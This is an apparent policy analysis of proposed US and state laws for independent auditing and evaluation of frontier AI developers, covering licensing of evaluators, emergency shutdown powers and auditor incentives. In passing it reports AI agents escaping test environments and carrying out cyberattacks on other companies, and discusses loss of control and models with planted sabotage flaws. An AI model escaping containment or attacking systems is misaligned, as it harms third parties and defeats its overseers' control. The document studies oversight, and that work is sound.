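The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft, appeared on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one to review them twice a year and whenever the director asked. The draft itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act*, combines the two kinds of review by having the IVO audit compliance with the Act and judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate.

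The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Seven weeks later, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. It keeps the licensed IVOs but separates the two reviews. The bill covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years count as "large" frontier developers and would need a yearly compliance audit. Those that have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion count as "very large" and would need that audit and an adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO.

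These thresholds would cover a well-funded start-up long before its annual revenue passed Illinois's $500 million. A laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue would fall outside both laws. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the scheme, would have to take advances in efficiency into account but could only raise the thresholds. That looks like a mistake, because as training becomes more efficient, developers will need less computing power to build a dangerous model.

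Large developers would have to arrange their first compliance audit within a year of enactment. The auditor would need demonstrated competence but no licence. It would have to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would send the redacted report to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in.

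Because the bill requires developers to comply with their frameworks, a developer that failed the audit could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of each violation. A year-long violation would cost at most $365 million. That is about 11% of average annual AI spending for a developer that only just qualified as very large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

A very large developer would have to hire an IVO for an adequacy assessment within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. This avoids requiring assessments before anyone is qualified to do them. But if the Under Secretary licensed nobody, whether from caution or hostility, the assessments would never start.

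The IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This is an odd standard to give a safety evaluator, because an IVO may know a great deal about how a model could help with a cyberattack but very little about what it will do for medical research or economic growth. The standard also allows more catastrophic risk when a model is likely to do more good. Two IVOs could therefore agree about the danger but reach opposite conclusions because they valued the benefits differently. The Under Secretary could narrow such disagreements through the assessment regulations the bill calls for.

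The developer with the one-test framework would probably fail this assessment. The IVO would send its report, with recommended fixes, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Within 14 days, the developer would have to tell the IVO in writing what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. By day 30, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The IVO would report again at least every six months. If it decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so.

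However, the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the fixes. It sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, skipping a required response or misleading the Under Secretary, but not for having an inadequate framework. A developer could arguably respond on time, decline most of the recommendations and keep the model on the market. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and the value of the assessment may depend on those rules.

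**Emergency orders.** The government could use its strongest power only when a catastrophe was present or impending. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. After a full written finding, the Secretary could impose a renewable 90-day order. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

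The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports having the Commerce Department license IVOs and intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. This keeps officials out of routine technical decisions. But many frameworks will be inadequate without posing such a risk. In those cases the IVO can object, though it is unclear whether anyone has to act.

Incidents would also give officials grounds to examine a developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident a developer would have to report involve no harm. One is loss of control of a model, which on the post's reading covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. The developer would have 72 hours to report the escape. If the developer was very large, the Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment without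 waiting for the next six-monthly report.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, so a developer with no revenue could qualify on spending alone.

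Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither account mentions a standard that evaluators would have to apply. The review could therefore be a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment or a set of tests on the models.

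Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. According to CNA, the 72 hours would start when the evaluator completes its assessment, so an evaluator that discovered something alarming in the first week of a two-month review might not have to report it until the review was over. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour limit, but it starts when the IVO determines that the risk exists. If Anthropic's draft does say what CNA describes, it should be easy to fix.

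The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

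The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model before any court heard the case, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval first. Under the Act, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the Secretary's provisional order until a final order replaced it. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a hasty or politically motivated order, but it would delay action in the most urgent cases.

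Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The company has a direct interest in this, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, including the President, restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders.

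Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. From what is public, he seems right. The draft replaces licensing with registration and requires the government to go through a court to impose an emergency halt. It may be firmer on lawsuits, since Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June framework that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer a safe harbour from liability under state law.

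### California's November 2026 recommendations

California's recommendations would make a voluntary scheme for evaluators compulsory for developers. They would also revive ideas from SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers and a "kill switch" for their models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies.

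The Government Operations Agency's report, which Newsom presented on 18 November, proposes that the state, rather than AI companies, set the baseline standards the companies must meet. Random Lengths News reports that independent testing and verification would cover training and development as well as deployment. According to UA.News, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

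Of the proposals here, this one is closest to Hadfield and Clark's original theory, because the state would decide what developers must achieve and private bodies would work out how to test for it. It would restore much of what SB 813 lost when legislators removed its standards commission.

It would also change what a compliance audit can achieve. A developer that followed the one-test framework perfectly could still fail, because the IVO would measure the developer against the state's standard. If that standard is demanding, the compliance audit would largely serve as an adequacy assessment too, but every developer could pass a weak standard and still be unsafe. The hard judgment about acceptable risk would therefore move from the developer and the IVO to the agency that writes the standard, which at least answers to voters.

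The shutdown power would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would apply immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong. CalMatters' story on the recommendations describes a narrower power, for when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Legislators will need to decide whether officials must first give the company a chance to do so.

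The report also recommends letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Audits under Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act would not limit this directly, although the Act's IVOs would have to consider catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bills based on the report.

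### Government review

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the government itself examine AI models. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release. They would have to give access again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations.

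Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is strong, because a tester may need to know government secrets to tell whether a model's advice on a weapon is dangerous. Government review would also solve other problems, since the NSA would not depend on developers for its income and would have a right of entry that no private evaluator has today. It would also have 30 days, far more than the four business days that SecureBio got to test OpenAI's Astra.

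But the bill, though strict, leaves gaps. A review before deployment might come too late to stop AI agents from breaking out of test environments, as the ones that alarmed California did. The NSA would also be looking for dangerous capabilities in a model, so it could easily miss a company that ignores its own safety procedures. And if the government doesn't finish a review on time, the developer may deploy anyway, so an overworked NSA would in effect approve models by default.

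These weaknesses make NSA review a poor replacement for private evaluation, but it would be a useful addition. The NSA could test for weapons risks that depend on classified knowledge while an IVO monitored the developer's practices and its internal use of models.

The bill would go well beyond President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days. Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It went to two House committees and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it.

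### What a federal law would do to the state laws

A federal law could block Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws in these areas. California's November recommendations would be vulnerable too, because they would impose duties on developers.

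The FRONTIER Act does not delay its ban on state laws, but it would give developers a year to publish a federal framework. If the next Congress passed the same text in early 2027, states could no longer enforce their own framework requirements, and for up to a year no American law might require a developer to have a framework. Audits would be less affected, because the first federal compliance audits would be due in early 2028, about when Illinois's were supposed to begin.

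California's two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, might survive the FRONTIER Act, because it would displace only laws that impose obligations on developers and these impose them on evaluators. AB 1405 would still lose much of its purpose for frontier developers, because it governs audits of compliance with state law and they would have less state law to comply with. SB 813's credential does not depend on state safety duties in the same way, so California could keep designating IVOs even if it could no longer make a developer hire one.

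## How a regime decides who is qualified to evaluate

Where no law applies, the developer decides who is qualified to evaluate it. In November 2026 OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its internal models. In many cases it can also approve the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI picked well, but no official would have had grounds to object if it had picked weak groups.

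A legislature has four ways to reduce a developer's say in who is qualified to evaluate its AI. Registration puts anyone who files the right disclosures on a public list. Designation gives a title to evaluators who choose to apply and meet published criteria. Licensing bars anyone without the government's permission from doing the work. Accreditation has a specialist body check the evaluator against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for organisations that certify how companies manage AI.

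| Method | Example | What someone checks | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | California's AB 1405 | Whether the auditor has filed its disclosures | State agency | On entry; the auditor reports material changes within 90 days |
| Designation | California's SB 813 | Expertise, methods and independence | State agency | On application; the IVO then reports on itself every year |
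| Licensing | The FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A detailed assessment plan, and independence from the AI industry | Commerce Department | On application; the department can revoke the licence later |
| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 42006 | Procedures and staff, including auditors at work | National accreditation body | At least every two years |

Illinois, the only state that makes frontier developers undergo an audit, uses none of these methods.

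### Illinois's short test

Illinois sets a standard for auditors but does not appoint anyone to check in advance whether they meet it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

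The wording doesn't clearly require those experts to work on the audit itself. An accounting firm that once hired a couple of red-teamers could claim the necessary experience. A new company founded by excellent safety researchers might have to argue that employing its own founders counts.

The developer therefore makes the first judgment about an auditor's competence, and officials can review it only after the audit is over. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. The state receives a redacted copy, so it could object to an auditor whose staff list included no AI specialists.

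James and Chase Malackowski criticise this test in The Korea Times, pointing out that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. They write that the state has described "a profession that does not exist". They run an AI assurance company and would gain from such a profession, but they are right about what the statute omits.

The argument that the Act rules out testing laboratories that have research relationships with developers is less convincing. The Act bars a financial interest, and a laboratory that has tested a developer's models under a research agreement does not obviously have one. If Illinois officials adopted the stricter reading, they would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

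### The proposed federal licence

The FRONTIER Act copies Illinois's test almost word for word for its yearly compliance audits. It reserves licences for the IVOs that would assess the very largest developers. An applicant would have to send the Commerce Department a plan that covers, according to the bill's text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use
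- how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the assessments

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could license an IVO only after finding, among other things, that the applicant is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one client. The Under Secretary would also have to find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

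The licensing standard is demanding, because an IVO can recommend a fix but can't ensure that the developer makes it. Since "adequate" has no settled meaning in this field, a hostile Under Secretary could refuse every applicant and a lenient one could approve almost anybody. The bill allows expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences, which should help if the Under Secretary listens to them.

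The licensing provisions set no expiry date, but they would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on certain findings, including that an IVO's methods are obsolete. This suits AI, where a team that could competently test the models of 2026 may not be able to test those of 2028. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs good reason to put their objections in writing, and perhaps to pad their reports with minor ones.

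The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This is a better check than reading the IVO's paperwork because it can show that the findings are wrong.

The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This makes careful licensing more important, because the Under Secretary, rather than the courts, would be mainly responsible for policing the quality of IVOs.

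Congress would get a yearly review of the market from the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency. The review would cover how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the AI industry. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, but the licensing rules could take 180 days, so very few IVOs might be licensed by then.

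### Accreditation and Europe's notified bodies

Accreditation is the closest check on how an auditor works. A national accreditation body examines a certifier's procedures, checks its staff's competence and watches its auditors on the job, then returns at regular intervals. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI before they assess a company.

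Those auditors look at a company's AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its AI work. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies what such a system must contain. A certificate shows that the company has an orderly process, which is useful but far from showing that its models are safe. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had earned a certificate, and in 2026 its AI agents were among those that broke out of test environments. The certifier may not have missed anything, because its job was to check the process.

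The general standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, is closer to what a group like METR does. But it requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid for their purpose, which AI evaluators often can't do yet.

The European Union combines accreditation with government approval. For some high-risk AI systems, its AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are private organisations that member states approve to check products. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it checks, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must always have enough staff who know the relevant types of AI and data. It must also have liability insurance, whereas the FRONTIER Act offers immunity.

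In the EU, a national authority assesses each applicant to become a notified body and monitors it after approval. Accreditation is optional, but it shortens the period for objections by the European Commission and other member states from two months to two weeks. This screening is far more thorough than Illinois's, although notified bodies have a mixed record with medical devices.

The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT itself or appoint independent experts to do so, whereas notified bodies do not check the models themselves. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and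 Governance* (2026) notes. The code excuses a developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one.

### Accountants and testers

An auditor of a frontier developer needs skills in both auditing and technical testing, which few organisations combine. Suppose a developer promises that a filter will block requests for help with pathogens, and that its staff will review every flagged account within a day. An accounting firm knows how to draw a fair sample of the flagged accounts, compare the timestamps and document the work so that another auditor could reach the same conclusion. But it may never notice that the filter misses requests written in a simple code. A specialist tester might find that flaw in an afternoon, but may not know how to choose the sample and may never have signed an opinion that other people will rely on.

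The Malackowskis expect accounting firms to hire the technical talent they lack, but think it will be harder to fit that talent into a formal method of assurance. This seems right. A red-teamer at an accounting firm who gets past a filter on the fortieth attempt still has to reach a conclusion about whether the filter works.

Some evaluations also need a third kind of knowledge, about the people who will use the system, which expertise in hacking or biology doesn't provide. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that the same product needs a completely different evaluation if its users are under 18.

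Firms can combine these skills by buying one another, as Deloitte did with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, or by subcontracting. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO give parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality, but the IVO would stay responsible for the whole report. Subcontracting is the quickest solution, but a lead firm that can't recognise poor technical work will just attach a red team's findings to its report unchecked.

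Even specialists lack adequate methods. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. The investigators were some of the most experienced people available, and a licensing exam would not have made them better at this work.

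### Building a profession from within

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and staff or leaders of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of whom signed in a personal capacity.

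The letter sets five conditions for credible evaluation inside a company. Evaluators should be independent, work alongside other evaluators with different expertise, be open about their methods and findings, be protected from retaliation and have the same access as a highly privileged employee. Most of these concern how developers should treat evaluators. The letter's only requirement for competence is "deep relevant technical expertise", and it gives no method for establishing who has it.

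It is much more precise about independence. A developer should not own or govern its evaluator, give it other significant business or pay it according to its findings. That would probably rule out Accenture as Anthropic's embedded evaluator, because Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, as NPR reports. Illinois's ban on financial interests might not, since a business partnership with a company is different from a stake in it.

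The letter cites AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which an evaluator works, as an example of terms that the field could adopt more widely. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already used it. The standard requires evaluators to disclose facts that readers need, such as how many days they had, but it does not certify their competence. Such disclosure can be useful, as when SecureBio reported that its test of OpenAI's Astra lasted four days.

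Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI has run a pilot audit and published an auditing framework with 47 co-authors. The framework's four "AI Assurance Levels" grade how deep an audit went, from a limited check over a fixed period to continuous verification that could catch a company trying to deceive the auditor. A common scale would stop a developer from presenting a two-week review as equivalent to a year inside the company.

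In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A licensing agency could borrow from this guidance.

None of these bodies can bar a bad evaluator from practising, as can happen to doctors and accountants. An evaluator that ignores AEF-1 loses only some reputation among people who know the standard. The AI Evaluator Forum seems aware of this, since its letter calls for such conditions to be codified and enforced.

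Outsiders may not accept evaluators chosen by their own profession. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. For example, an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. People in the field reply that AI research has always been a small community and that former employees of developers are well suited to testing models. Both sides are right, which makes the FRONTIER Act's requirement that evaluators be independent of the whole industry hard to apply. An official who applied it strictly could disqualify most of the people who can do the work.

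### The size of the field

The field is small but growing fast. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes developers turning to a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and then won commitments of about $71 million in six months, though commitments are not the same as money received. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has grown from 8 staff to about 30.

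The number of officially qualified third-party AI safety evaluators and auditors in the United States is unknown, because California has not designated any independent verification organizations (IVOs) yet, Illinois keeps no list, and Congress has not passed a licensing law.

Mandatory evaluation might need roughly 100 to 150 people across the five companies that, along with the chipmaker NVIDIA, signed the White House pledges in September. Apollo Research is putting a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. A team of that size at each of the five companies would require 30 evaluators, about as many people as Vals AI employs. Apollo is doing only one of OpenAI's four assessments, so a fuller programme might need several times that number. Finding that many good evaluators would be difficult, but much easier than staffing an audit profession for thousands of listed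 companies.

### Objective criteria for an unsettled science

The strongest criticism of California's designation scheme came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. In a letter dated 25 August 2026, BSA (2026) complained that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications. Applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods. Yet customers, courts and the public might trust an IVO because the state had designated it. BSA would prefer California to rely on international standards and accreditation.

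SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has sufficient expertise but lets the agency decide how much is sufficient, which BSA rightly identifies as a weakness. If the agency sets a low standard, a weak evaluator with state approval could do more harm than one without it, because fewer people would question its findings.

But BSA also argues that California is acting too early, since evaluation methods are still developing and the state might favour the wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with its demand for validated methods. If the science is too undeveloped for the state to judge an evaluator's methods, an accreditation body will also have trouble judging them.

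Supporters of flexible criteria think the law should leave methods open because evaluation is still immature. Fathom argues that fixed rules won't work and that verifiers should be free to improve their methods, as long as the government can revoke their licences when their work fails in practice. Similarly, when NIST, the federal standards agency, outlined a standard for AI testing in 2025, it did not expect the standard to prescribe particular methods, because they were changing too quickly.

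A test that is hard in January may be useless by December, which is a good reason not to write a benchmark into law. An evaluator legally required to run an outdated test would waste time it could spend on a better one. The pace of change is a much weaker reason to leave every qualification unspecified. A legislature could require secure computer systems and named technical staff, and ban evaluators from owning shares in their clients, without locking current testing methods into law. An experience requirement is harder to set, because requiring five years from every applicant would exclude newcomers and most existing groups.

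Fathom's alternative is to judge verifiers by results, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years because nothing had yet gone wrong. Regulators could get results sooner by giving each applicant a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage code under certain conditions, and seeing who finds it. Laboratories in other fields already take similar tests, analysing samples whose contents the organisers know. Regulators could change the flaw every year so that the test kept up with the models. Such a test would be more objective than counting years of experience, and it would not require evaluators to use a particular method.

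Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that the wider scientific community could also judge evaluators. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view. A developer would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because other researchers could see how little the evaluator had done. This scrutiny would complement an official credential well but would not replace one, since some of the most important evidence, such as how a model could help build a weapon, has to stay secret.

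### Whether mandates must wait for auditors

In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1405 as a way to identify reliable AI auditors in case the law later required audits. BSA would instead have legislators first decide where independent verification is necessary, then build a system of verifiers. Virginia's law only directs state officials to study whether an IVO framework is feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper. Legislators in Ohio and Connecticut have also taken up measures on IVOs.

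Illinois instead set a date for audits and left the market to supply the auditors. The growth of METR and Vals AI gives this approach some support, because it shows that evaluators can expand quickly when there is demand for their work. But they grew before any American audit requirement took effect, so their growth is also evidence that the field can grow without one. Even with enough money, evaluators can hire people faster than they can develop methods.

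Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature, because developers' claims about whether they could lose control of a model are mostly too vague to verify. She thinks evaluators should first do the scientific work of producing better evidence. A mandate could fund many more auditors without giving them anything precise to check.

This is a serious problem for adequacy assessments but a smaller one for compliance audits, which only compare a developer's records with its promises. A legislature can therefore require compliance audits soon. Illinois allowed 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits, which should be enough time to train auditors. Adequacy assessments will involve more guesswork for some time, but a guess by an outsider who has seen the evidence is probably better than leaving the developer to judge itself.

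Lawmakers face a harder problem if good evaluators are still scarce when the duty begins. Illinois makes no allowance for this, so a developer that can't find a strong auditor will probably hire a weak one. The EU's code of practice excuses the developer in that case, which gives it little reason to search hard. For adequacy assessments, the FRONTIER Act would start a one-year period only when the first licensed IVO is available.

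Under that last solution, licensing a single IVO would be enough to start the deadline running for every very large developer. If no others got a licence in the following year, all of those developers would need the same IVO, which might have room for only one of them. The rest could face daily fines for not hiring an IVO, even though the only one had turned them away. Congress could avoid this by starting the deadline only once the licensed IVOs had enough capacity to serve all the developers. It should also set a final date after which a government institute would do any assessments that the IVOs could not, so that neither a shortage of evaluators nor a reluctant Under Secretary could postpone them indefinitely.

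## Who pays the evaluator and how payment affects findings

Even a competent evaluator may withhold unfavorable findings if reporting them would cost it money. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. California and Illinois both leave that arrangement in place.

### When leniency pays

An auditor gains by softening a report when:

**chance of losing the client × future fees > chance of getting caught × penalty**

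The chance of losing the client means the increase in that chance caused by an adverse report. The penalty includes fines, loss of the evaluator's licence and loss of other clients after a scandal.

Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next five years. An adverse report would raise its chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. The developer has also promised a $1 million bonus for a clean report. If the firm writes a lenient report, it has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost it $30 million. These numbers and the changes in the table are invented.

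| Rules | Expected cost of an adverse report | Expected cost of leniency | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% × $10 million + $1 million bonus = $5 million | 5% × $30 million = $1.5 million | Yes |
| Ban on bonuses | 40% × $10 million = $4 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Ban on bonuses, and a doubled penalty | $4 million | 5% × $60 million = $3 million | Yes |
| Ban on bonuses, and officials repeat many audits | $4 million | 25% × $30 million = $7.5 million | No |
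| Ban on bonuses, and officials choose the auditor | 5% × $10 million = $0.5 million | $1.5 million | No |

Banning result-based pay removes the crudest incentive to report favorable findings, but the auditor still has future fees from the client to protect. Penalties alone would have to exceed $80 million to make honesty more profitable here, which may be more than the firm is worth. Limiting how many years an auditor can serve one client reduces the future fees at stake, as does banning the auditor from selling that client other services.

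The condition leaves out that many auditors are honest even when it costs them money. It also leaves out that others may favor a client without noticing, so a higher penalty would not deter them. A reputation for leniency can also attract new clients, which makes the incentive to be lenient stronger than the loss of one contract suggests.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested the effect of a regulator changing several of these terms at once. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on its system of environmental audits.

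Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

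Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

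- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

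Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. Repeat measurements showed that only 41% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

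Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the average reading at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

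The plants' response suggests that honest audits change behaviour when someone punishes bad results. An honest assessor under the federal FRONTIER Act could find an AI developer's safety plan inadequate, but the bill does not clearly require the developer to fix it.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements provide a weak incentive if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

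The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The research funder 3ie, which supported the study, says the revised scheme cited its findings.

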